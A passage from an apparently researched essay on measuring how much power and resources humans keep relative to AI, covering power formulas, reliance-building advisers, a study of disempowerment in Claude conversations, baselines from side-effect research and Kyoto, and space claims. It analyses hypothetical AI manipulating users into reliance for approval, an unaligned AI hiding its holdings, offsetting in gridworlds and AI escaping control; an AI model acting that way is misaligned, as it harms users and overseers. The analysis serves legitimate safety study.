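where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. Suppose ξ is 1. Two people with 3 bits each give a P of 2, but if one has 5 bits and the other has 1, P is only 0.91, although the bits still add up to 6. No gain for one of two people who start with 1 bit each can compensate for the other's loss of that bit. To protect each person's last bit in this way against gains by everybody else on Earth, ξ would have to be about 33.

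Adding a person lowers P unless that person is infinitely powerful. Two people with 3 bits of power each give a lower P than one person with 3 bits. P therefore works better for comparing policies for a fixed population than for tracking humanity over centuries.

More importantly, P measures an amount of power, not a share, because the formula leaves out the AI's power. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI that tries to empower people might gain even more power for itself. For example, it might publish everything it learns from research, but only the AI may understand some of the findings well enough to use them. Suppose the number of goals people can attain with certainty rises from 8 to 16, while the AI's number rises from 8 to 1,024. People gain one bit of power, but their share of the total bits falls from 50% to 29%, and their share of attainable goals falls from 50% to 1.5%.

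Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power also rises. On Christiano's view it is a problem, because influence over the distant future is relative. Comparing the two sides also requires a common unit. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write the gap between AI's capability and human control as one quantity minus the other, but concede that neither has an agreed scale. Even with an agreed scale, the two sides' control need not add up to 100%, because an outcome can depend on both at once.

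### Losing control to an adviser

People could lose control even to an AI that only gives advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an AI's advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance on the adviser changes after each message:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

η (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. A driver might check an assistant's directions at first, stop checking because they are usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way alone.

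Oberman sets four conditions for measuring power in this setting. The measure must not depend on a probability distribution over goals. It must reflect the ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes already are. The adviser's power must be zero if its messages have no effect, and must equal the power of an agent acting directly if the person always obeys. Finally, the difference between two values must show how much the person has lost. POWER fails the first two conditions and empowerment fails the last.

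Oberman instead defines a person's power as what they can guarantee themselves under each goal they might have, whatever the adviser says. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, greater reliance never raises any of these guarantees. This ranking needs no assumption about which goals are likely.

The central theorem concerns an adviser that gets rewards for the user's approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less helpful message that builds reliance. The second option costs it c in approval now, but every later round brings extra approval of α times ε, because people who rely on an adviser question it less. If reliance never fades, building it pays when

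γ > c/(αη + c)

where γ is the weight the adviser gives each round relative to the one before. With c = 0.1, α = 1 and η = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.91. If γ is 0.95, the adviser does best by building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice 47% of the time, and then only answering questions. If γ is 0.99, it continues until the figure reaches about 90%.

The length of the relationship matters as much as the adviser's goal. In the example with γ at 0.95, the adviser never tries to build reliance if a reset wipes it all out after every 15 rounds, but it does if the reset comes after every 16. Oberman also proves that finding low reliance at the start does not limit the later loss. A permanent cap on ε can limit how far the person's guarantees fall at any point, but it doesn't reverse what the adviser has already changed in the world.

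These guarantees assume the worst possible advice, so a person who relies on an aligned adviser has no more power by this measure than one who relies equally on a manipulator. Oberman credits good advice separately when calculating the overall loss. The model also leaves out people who learn from advice and make better plans of their own, as well as advisers who change what people want.

### Indicators from the real world

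For an AI system already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a measure that needs only records of what happened. Let p be how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and q how often the same outcomes would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list. The outcomes then reveal at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

bits about which goal each person was pursuing. With eight equally likely goals, a success rate of 90% and a chance rate of 12.5%, this is 2.25 bits out of a possible 3. If the chance rate is also 90%, it is zero. The formula can therefore distinguish an AI that responds to people's goals from one whose fixed behaviour happens to suit them. A system that reliably did the opposite of what people wanted would also score above zero, so one has to check that p is higher than q. Somebody also has to know what each person was trying to do.

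Applying such formulas to a whole society would require a list of everyone's possible goals and a model of how the world would respond to each. Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument about states' dependence on citizens' work also covers the economy and culture, suggest indicators that are easier to collect. The last column of the table gives examples of how each indicator could rise without any loss of human control.

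| Area | Proposed indicators | How they could rise while people stay in control |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes; unsupervised AI spending | owners set the goals and can replace the AI |
| Culture | the fraction of popular content that AI creates; how common and how deep relationships with AIs are | people use AI to make the films they want |
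| Politics | the complexity of legislation; AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security | legislators use AI to understand complicated laws but still make the decisions |

Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how well democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. This measure comes closest to counterfactual control, but the dispute over Gilens and Page's findings shows how hard such influence is to measure. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

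*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to counting AI use mainly because programmers may still be getting exactly the software they want even if AI writes everybody's code. The post suggests supplementing usage figures with interviews and checking whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more control than one who asks an AI for pictures and picks the best.

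Approval rates have a similar problem. An official who approves 99% of an AI's decisions may be carefully checking an excellent system or may be signing everything unread. The post proposes testing overseers by sending them examples they ought to flag. Catching 95 of 100 planted errors would suggest that the official is checking the decisions, while catching only two would suggest that the AI is in effect making them.

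A commenter on the post noted that planted errors will mostly resemble failures that somebody already expects. Overseers may also spot a real problem but respond slowly, or keep quiet because they fear liability. Catching an error shows that the official is paying attention, but the official has control only if a rejection stops the decision.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct large-scale evidence about individuals, drawn from 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The study therefore measures whether people direct their own choices,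 not how much effect those choices can have. A prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values would not count as disempowered.

A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly looked for the potential for disempowerment, such as an AI confirming a delusion or a user handing over moral decisions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations.

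About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, and severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software, the most common subject.

About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably minimums, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

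They examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user's reliance was growing in the way Oberman's model describes. Their results may not apply to other companies' assistants, and they warn against treating the rates as precise. They also did not compare Claude's advice with advice from friends, horoscopes or websites, so the study can't show whether Claude left people with more or less control than they would otherwise have had.

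In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The increase also appeared within the highest-risk subjects, so a change of topics does not fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started rating conversations.

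Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they had visibly adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted against their values, which they often regretted. Asking people whether they feel in control could therefore miss those whom an AI has misled. Training an AI to earn such ratings could also give it the same incentive as Oberman's adviser.

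## Choosing the baseline date

Suppose somebody mistakenly hands an unaligned AI 20% of the world's resources, and humans then lose 1% of their remaining share every year. A century later they have about 29% of the total. They have kept about 29% of their share if the baseline is just before the handover, or about 37% if it is just after.

| Baseline | Human share at the baseline | Part of it left after a century | Question it answers |
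|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100%, if no unaligned AI holds anything yet | 29% | How much have people lost of what they have now? |
| Just before an unaligned AI first holds resources | 100% by definition | 29% | How much have people lost to unaligned AI altogether? |
| Just after it first holds them | 80% | 37% | How well have people competed since then? |
| One year earlier, reset every year | 29.6% | 99% | How fast is the share falling now? |
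| The same year in an imagined world without the AI | 100%, if humanity survives | 29% | How much difference did the AI make? |

"Today" is the easiest date to measure, but it keeps moving. Christiano published *The strategy-stealing assumption* on 16 September 2019, so his "today" is more than seven years old. The figure of 100% is also an assumption, because nobody can reliably check whether any AI system now in use has goals of its own.

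A baseline just before an unaligned AI first holds resources needs no measurement, since humans have 100% by definition. Christiano's example starts just after that moment, with humans at 99%. His baseline suits the strategy-stealing assumption, which concerns how well humans compete once they have a rival, but it leaves out the mistake that created the rival. In the table's example, humans lose 20 percentage points through the mistake and another 51 over the following century. A mistake need not lead to further loss. In an example from Xu's *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an AI gets 10% of the power and uses it all to make paperclips, so humans lose only that 10%.

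People may not notice when an unaligned AI first holds resources. Suppose it starts with 1% of all resources, hides until it has 10%, and eventually has 55%. Humans have then kept 45 of their original 99 percentage points, or about 45%. If they set the baseline at the date they discovered the AI's holdings, they seem to have kept 45 of 90, or half.

Imagining a world without AI doesn't help when comparing shares of influence, because humans would have no rivals there and would hold 100% for as long as they survived. It does help when comparing amounts. If people have 87 of the world's 300 units of resources but would have had only 50 without AI, they have lost 71% of their share but have 74% more resources.

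### Resetting the baseline every year

If humans lose 1% of their remaining share every year, then

share after n years = starting share × 0.99ⁿ

If humans lose 1% of their remaining share of influence each year, they have 99% of the starting share after one year, half after 69 years, 37% after a century and 10% after about 230 years. A government that compared each year with the one before, and investigated only losses of more than 2%, would never investigate this decline. If it investigated once the share had fallen 5% below a fixed baseline, it would do so in the sixth year.

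Humanity's share can be measured yearly, because multiplying the yearly ratios together gives the correct total. But it is a mistake to judge each year's loss without counting the losses from earlier years.

### Baselines in research on AI side effects

AI researchers have had to choose baselines for the more modest purpose of getting an AI to do a task without needless damage. One method rewards the AI for doing the task and subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares.

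The *starting state* is the world as it was when the AI began. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, who eats it if it reaches the end of the belt. Eating the sushi changes the world irreversibly. The AI learned to take the sushi off the belt under two of the three ways of measuring the difference from the starting state. Similarly, an AI trained to keep humanity's share at its starting level would have a reason to stop people from spending their savings.

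The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would have been if the AI had never acted. It solves the sushi problem, because the diner eats in that world too. But in another gridworld, the AI earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would break if it stayed on a belt. Under five of the eight penalties they tested, Krakovna and colleagues found what they call *offsetting*, in which the AI rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken had the AI never acted.

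Offsetting matters for humanity's share if an AI greatly benefits people. Suppose an AI prevents a war that would have destroyed half of everything people own, so they have 100 units instead of 50. If the AI then takes 50 for itself, people are no worse off than they would have been without it, so by this baseline they have lost nothing.

*Stepwise inaction* compares the world with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing instead of its latest action. The AI is penalized once for each effect and gains nothing by undoing it later, so it left the vase off the belt in every test. Like the yearly reset, this baseline can miss delayed harm. If an AI drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whether or not the AI does anything more, so the comparison shows no harm when it lands.

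Researchers try to catch such harm by projecting the future twice, once with the latest action and once without it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where this fails. An AI has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The AI receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, so it has no further reason to close the door.

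A contract could have the same effect on humanity's share. Suppose an AI persuades a company to sign a contract that transfers its data centres in five years. In the fifth year, the transfer goes ahead even if the AI does nothing that year, so a comparison for that year alone shows no loss. A projection made in the first year would include the loss, but would give the AI no reason to cancel the contract before it took effect.

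Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to a baseline that runs from the start, which also brings back offsetting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, observe that some offsetting is desirable. We want the AI to close the door but not to put the vase back on the belt. Existing baselines encourage both or neither, so Lindner and colleagues call for a new one. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that undoing an old change can harm people who have since come to rely on it. For example, if an AI bought farmland a century ago and a town has grown up there, giving the land back to the sellers' heirs could force the residents out of their homes.

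Inaction may also be dangerous in itself. If an AI driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee is trivial compared with a crash, so an AI measured against inaction isn't penalized for it. Once AIs run the power grid, the electricity may go out if they stop acting. AIs could take a large part of what people own and still leave them better off than they would be without electricity. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the baseline be a policy experts know to be safe, but designing one takes time and is not always possible.

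This work is all at an early stage. The 2018 experiments used a perfect simulator and calculated how easily the AI could get from every state to every other, which is impossible in all but small worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) finds that such measures still work only in fairly simple settings, partly because they require the AI to observe the whole state of the world. Researchers have not settled on a baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, more than four years after Krakovna and colleagues recommended against it.

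More recent work on AI agents is narrower. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a system that blocks an agent's actions if they would be hard to reverse. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) limits the comparison with inaction to items listed in a contract, such as financial ledgers and legal commitments. An action has a side effect if it changes a listed item and the agent cannot immediately and freely undo the change. This makes the comparison practical for a payment or a deleted database, but nobody could write such a list for the long-run future.

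In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) judge whether an AI has done harm by comparing the world with one without the AI. They point out that this comparison doesn't show how bad the harm is, since a robot that breaks a vase does harm without causing a catastrophe. They add a second reference point, the value of a world that develops without any connection to what people want. If the world would be worth 100 to people without the AI and 20 if it had no connection to their wishes, an AI that leaves it worth 60 has done half the damage that complete indifference would do. A malicious AI could leave the world worth less than 20, though humanity's share would be zero under either indifference or malice.

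### The 1990 base year

Governments also had to choose a baseline date for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which industrialised countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The treaty generally set targets for 2008–2012 as a percentage of 1990 emissions.

The Soviet economy collapsed soon after 1990, and emissions fell with it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Russia and Ukraine agreed only to keep their emissions at or below 1990 levels, which were far above what they were emitting by 1997, and they could sell the difference. *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001) estimated in its central forecast that the two countries would have surplus permits for over a billion tonnes of carbon, worth $22–170 billion. Critics called this surplus "hot air" because it didn't reflect any effort to cut emissions.

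Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-Post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated how much difference the date made. The 36 countries that took part fully had to cut their emissions by 4% overall and cut them by 24%. But emissions in the former communist countries had already fallen before 1997 by an amount equal to 18.5% of the whole group's base-year emissions. If the treaty had subtracted that fall from the allowances, the target would have been a cut of 22.5%, and the group would have narrowly met it.

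Some countries also improved their position by changing their base year or the emissions counted in it. Victor and colleagues report that Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania chose base years before 1990 in which their emissions were 15–17% higher. This turned Eastern Europe's overall target from a 7% cut into a 3.3% increase on 1990. Australia used a rule that let countries count certain emissions from land use and forestry in their base year, which raised its base-year emissions by 31.6%.

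In climate negotiations, *grandfathering* means giving parties future rights in proportion to what they have or emit now. Suppose two countries with equal populations emit 90 and 10 units, and must together cut their emissions to 80. Grandfathering gives them 72 and 8, while equal shares per person give them 40 each. Using Christiano's 99% as the standard for what humans should keep is a form of grandfathering, because it entitles each party to the fraction it had at the start. Equal shares per head would depend on how many AI copies count as heads.

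Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity*, report that critics say grandfathering has no ethical basis and penalises the poorest countries. Its defenders argued that a moderate amount of grandfathering made agreement more realistic and took account of the cost of cutting emissions at home. Robiou du Pont and colleagues reply that the argument about domestic costs no longer applies if countries can pay for cuts elsewhere.

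Equal shares per person can still depend on the date the count begins. One method gives everyone equal total emissions from 1990 to 2100. The United States, Canada and Australia have already emitted so much that their allowances under this method turn negative before 2035. Starting the count in 1950 would be even less favourable to countries with high past emissions.

Climate researchers have also run into the reset problem. Many studies of countries' fair shares start from current emissions and allow a gradual transition to a fair level. Suppose a country emits 100, its fair level is 20, and a 2015 study gives it 20 years to reach that level in equal steps, so its limit for 2030 is 40. If it cuts nothing for five years and a new study gives it 20 years from 2020, its limit for 2030 rises to 60. A pledge to emit 70 in 2030 then misses the limit by 10 instead of 30, so the delay makes the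 country look better. Robiou du Pont and colleagues avoid this by starting each country at its fair level immediately. A country that can't cut its own emissions that fast has to pay for cuts elsewhere.

### When descendants have different values

Over long periods, people lose influence to their descendants as well as to rivals. Christiano imagines a sixteenth-century noble who has very specific wishes for the future but no obvious way to make later generations carry them out. The noble can push the culture in roughly the right direction or encourage people like himself to have more children. But if he thinks later generations will be wiser and should get what they want, he only has to make sure that civilisation survives without doing anything rash.

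Suppose each generation passes on 80% of its influence to people who use it as that generation would have wished. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, only about 1% of the influence is still used as the noble's generation would have wished. Judged by the noble's values, then, humans lost nearly all their influence before AI arrived. If the values test instead uses the values of whoever is alive at the time, humanity's share stays at 100% throughout. But updating the values in this way is another form of reset, and it would also hide slow persuasion by AI.

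Christiano calls this the most important way strategy-stealing has failed historically, but he is only about a tenth as worried about it as about other ways values could change. One reason is that our values exist because many earlier generations gave way to their successors, so he is inclined to "pay it forward". He also finds it fairly clear that he should empathise with later generations, since he could have been born into one, but much less clear when he should empathise with an AI.

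The appeal to what we owe earlier generations doesn't by itself exclude AIs, since they learn from human writing and would also come after us. Christiano's argument therefore relies on people of different generations being more like each other than like AIs. That is a reasonable basis for treating descendants differently from AIs, but it weakens as descendants change, as he admits. He is less happy about changes that might come from genetic engineering or from new technology interacting with culture.

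He also feels that his values are better than those of earlier generations, so he is open to thinking that later generations' values will be better still. This is weak evidence, because people judge the past by their present values. Even if values changed at random, every generation would think its own were the best so far, and an AI that had replaced us might think the same about its goals. Better evidence would be a change that the earlier generation would have accepted after learning more. A noble who defended serfdom because he thought peasants couldn't manage their own affairs might have changed his mind on seeing them do it. But if he cared most about his church, he would probably still see its decline as a loss.

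Christiano's less important reason for not worrying is that handing over influence may become optional. In 2019 he saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, and people could then have the machines keep following those people's present values. But then later generations would not get the influence that "pay it forward" says we should pass on, so this prospect is most reassuring to someone who doesn't accept his main reason.

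### Announcing the date in advance

The Kyoto targets, agreed in 1997, used 1990 as the main baseline year, so no government could raise its baseline by emitting more. A future date gives everyone a reason to grab resources before it arrives. Suppose governments announce that they will permanently freeze all shares of influence in 2040. A company with 1% could double its share by skipping safety tests on its AI, but this would create a 10% chance that the AI escapes control and takes everything. The company's expected share would rise from 1% to 1.8%, while everyone else's combined expected share would fall from 99% to about 88%.

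If ten such companies did this, and their risks were independent, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 35%. Each company's expected share would be 0.7%, less than it started with. But no company could improve its position by holding back alone, because if the other nine went ahead, its expected share would be only 0.39%.

Governments could weaken this incentive by averaging each party's share over ten years. A company that doubled its share from 1% to 2% in the final year would raise its average only to 1.1%. Governments could also choose a date that had already passed, which would remove the incentive, but only if everyone trusted them not to change the date later. A baseline that resets every year would renew the incentive each year.

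## How much of space is reachable and who may claim it

Almost everything that humans and AIs might one day divide has no owner yet, and almost none of it is on Earth. Sunlight is the nearest example. By the time the Sun's light has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc with an area of πr², so the fraction it receives is

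πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and orbits 149.6 million km from the Sun, so it receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If people kept all the sunlight that reaches Earth and AIs collected the rest, people would have less than a billionth of the total.

### The reachable universe

Something leaving Earth today could eventually reach at least 10^21 stars. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), calculates that light leaving now could reach any galaxy currently within 16.5 billion light-years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those close enough to observe.

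The limit exists because the space between clusters of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. A ray of light has to cross wider and wider gaps, so it passes fewer galaxies every year. If we measure distances by where galaxies are now, a ray that left at the Big Bang could eventually cover 62.9 billion light-years. It would have covered 46.4 billion by today, and a ray leaving today could cover only the remaining 16.5 billion.

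Each year of waiting shortens the reachable radius of 16.5 billion light-years by one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or about three galaxies. Astronomers can still see a galaxy after it crosses the limit, but nothing that leaves Earth after that can reach it. In about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group will remain within reach, because gravity holds them together.

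A spacecraft that averages 10% of the speed of light can reach a tenth of the distance that light can, and therefore a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies. It has to keep accelerating, because the expansion of space slows anything that coasts. Ord estimates that coasting could cut the reachable distance by as much as half.

These figures hold if dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If it weakened so much that the expansion stopped accelerating, the number of reachable galaxies would have no limit. If it grew stronger, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms. According to Ord, a constant density fits the measurements but is not certain. Since 2024, a galaxy survey by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona has found hints that dark energy is weakening.

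### What a delay costs

| Delay before leaving | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0000002%, or about 30 galaxies |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but 55 galaxies |

These are Ord's figures, except for the first row, which follows from the yearly loss. They support Christiano's view that the timing of space settlement matters little compared with who controls it. If humanity gave up one percentage point of its share of the reachable galaxies, it would lose about 200 million of them, as many as if it delayed every departure by some 50 million years.

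Ord points out that even a tiny improvement in speed, safety or the quality of what people eventually build would justify waiting. A decade's delay shrinks the radius of the reachable region by ten light-years, which spacecraft faster by one part in 1.65 billion would make up for. Stars also burn during the delay, but the lost starlight would matter little to a civilisation that could feed matter into black holes, which can turn 5.7% of that matter's mass into light.

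This assumes that everybody waits. If an unaligned AI left ten years before humans in equally fast craft, it would reach every galaxy first. If first arrivals kept what they found, humans would get none of it. Christiano's argument concerns the timetable of civilisation as a whole, so it doesn't cover the order in which rivals leave.

A slightly faster craft could cancel the head start, though. Suppose the AI's probes travel at 99% of the speed of light, and humans launch theirs ten years later at 99.9%. The human probes overtake after about 1,100 light-years, a small fraction of the way across the Milky Way, and arrive first everywhere farther out. A party that left early with slower probes could therefore lose almost all of reachable space to one that spent the decade improving its own.

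### Other civilisations

Ord's 20 billion galaxies are what humans could reach if there were no other civilisations. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much humanity could claim before meeting others. In its model, "grabby" civilisations all spread at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy and stop only where they meet one another, and no civilisation like ours can arise in space they already control.

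The argument starts from how early humans seem to have appeared. Suppose simple matter has to pass through n very unlikely steps, one after another, to produce a civilisation. The chance of completing them all within time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate of n. At that value, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation.

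Many small stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future. "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" calculates that over 99% would appear after today, unless advanced life requires fewer than three unlikely evolutionary steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations, which expand and prevent others from arising in the space they control, would explain why we are here so soon. If they are going to fill the universe, any civilisation that finds it empty must have appeared before they filled it.

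Hanson and colleagues estimate how common these civilisations are by treating the present as a typical time for one to begin. They infer how fast the civilisations expand from the fact that we see none. Slow expanders would be visible as huge altered regions long before they arrived. Civilisations expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from their expansion, so few observers would see them coming.

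The model implies that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. If our descendants expanded too, they would meet others in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, or 0.0005% to 0.15% of Ord's total.

Neighbours would also increase the loss from delay. Suppose another civilisation is approaching at nearly the speed of light and our descendants would meet it in 200 million years. If our descendants left ten years later, the meeting point would be about five light-years closer to Earth. If this happened in every direction, they would lose one part in 13 million of their territory. That is still tiny, but it is about 40 times the share they would lose to the same delay in an empty universe.

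Whether humans are early depends on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. They might not, because flares could sterilise them or one side could always face the star. There would then be much less of a puzzle for the grabby civilisations hypothesis to explain. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes life must develop much as it did on Earth, and that ocean worlds would avoid most of these problems. Nobody knows whether ocean worlds can produce civilisations. The estimate of how often grabby civilisations arise is also fragile, because it rests on a single date, when humans appeared.

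*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines might spread through space without changing its appearance much, so the absence of a visible frontier would be weak evidence that nobody is expanding. Ord describes how a civilisation could stay hidden by postponing visible work in each galaxy until the light from that work could no longer warn anyone ahead of the frontier. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes might be subtle. In that case, aliens could be expanding more slowly than the team estimates, and astronomers might find the edges of their territory as long arcs across the sky.

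Alien neighbours would reduce what humans and AIs from Earth have to divide, but would not by themselves change how they divide it.

### What governments have agreed

The main rules about claims in space come from two treaties, a set of non-binding principles and several national laws.

| Rule | Who accepts it or falls under it | Effect on claims |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | more than 110 countries, including the United States, Russia and China | Article II bars states from appropriating outer space or any celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using it or by occupying it |
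| Moon Agreement (1979) | 17 countries after Saudi Arabia left in 2024; none of the three above | the Moon and its resources are the "common heritage of mankind", and nobody can own resources that are still in place |
| American statute (2015) | American citizens and companies | they own the space resources they extract |
| Luxembourg statute (2017) | companies that Luxembourg authorises | space resources can be private property |
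| Artemis Accords (2020) | dozens of countries, but not Russia or China | extracting resources does not in itself amount to national appropriation |

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty mentions only "national" appropriation, and some entrepreneurs have tried to sell plots on the Moon by arguing that individuals are exempt. Most space lawyers disagree, because a private title has no legal force unless a state recognises it, and a state that did so would be exercising sovereignty that the treaty forbids.

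Extraction is more contentious. Supporters of the American approach compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. But asteroids don't replenish themselves as fish stocks can. An American company that mined a million-tonne asteroid until nothing was left would own all million tonnes of the material, without ever having owned the asteroid.

The parties to the Moon Agreement, by contrast, promise to set up an international system for sharing the benefits of mining when mining is about to become feasible. The agreement has little effect on who could mine because few countries have joined it, and none of the leading space powers have.

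A working group of the UN's space committee is trying to agree on principles on space resources that would cover everyone. Open Lunar's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports broad agreement in 2025 that the Outer Space Treaty and its ban on appropriation apply to space resources. But governments had not agreed on what the ban means for mining. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes a proposed principle very close to the Artemis Accords' position on extraction. That principle was still among the proposals without a "common understanding" in the October 2025 draft.

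In April 2026 the group was still going through the draft one principle at a time. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*, it planned to send governments a consolidated version by early September, hold up to six more meetings and reach consensus by 2027. Even then, the principles would be recommendations and, unlike a treaty, would not bind anyone.

### Orbits for AI data centres

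Companies are already claiming orbits around Earth for AI. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio use, approved SpaceX's plan to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that nine companies have such plans. Five are American, and SpaceX is the first of those five to win approval.

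Sunlight is plentiful in space, but few orbits close to Earth are in sunlight almost all the time. A satellite can stay in nearly continuous sunlight by following the line between day and night. According to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026), SpaceX's satellites would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km and measure 70 to 75 metres. If each used 100 kilowatts, a million of them would use 0.1 TW, nearly twice the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2025.

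The approval lets SpaceX use certain radio frequencies from certain orbits, and it lapses if the company launches too slowly. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. According to an earlier notice from the FCC (2026), SpaceX had asked to be exempt from deadlines and to use at least some of the frequencies on an "unprotected" basis, meaning it must not interfere with other users and cannot complain if they interfere with it.

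This is a much weaker legal claim than ownership, but it could still physically keep others out, because every satellite in a crowded orbit raises the risk of collision for the next operator. Smith reports that the FCC considered effects on astronomy and the environment to be outside its jurisdiction. No international body divides up low orbits, so the FCC, a national radio regulator, came closer than anyone else to deciding who gets them.

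The rules are clearer for geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, coordinates positions and frequencies there, mostly on a first-come, first-served basis. In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, eight equatorial countries claimed the parts of this orbit above their territory, but other governments rejected the claim. A slot protects its holder from interference but does not confer ownership of the space.

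### Asteroids, planets and other stars

None of these rules provides a way to acquire an asteroid or a planet. The Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming one but gives them the freedom to explore and use it. A company could therefore cover a small asteroid with solar panels and factories and occupy it for centuries without any title. Other states would have to show "due regard" for the company's activities, so the company might in practice have most of the benefits of ownership.

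AI complicates ownership further. Under the treaty, a country must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space, and going into space does not change who owns an object. An American company would therefore still own a probe that had begun to pursue goals of its own. Ownership is less clear for the probe's thousandth generation of copies, built from asteroid metal, since no company launched them and no person extracted the metal.

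The Moon Agreement covers only the solar system. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty has no such limit, so its ban on national appropriation formally extends to the most distant galaxy. But the treaty binds only states that are parties to it, and any of them can withdraw with a year's notice.

Beyond a certain distance, enforcing rules made on Earth would become physically impossible. Ord calculates that a traveller could reach a galaxy and get a signal back to Earth only if the galaxy is now within about 8.2 billion light-years, half the distance to the limit of what is reachable. That region contains an eighth of the reachable volume. If a settler in the other seven eighths broke a rule, nobody on Earth could ever find out.

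## Counting unclaimed resources in the baseline

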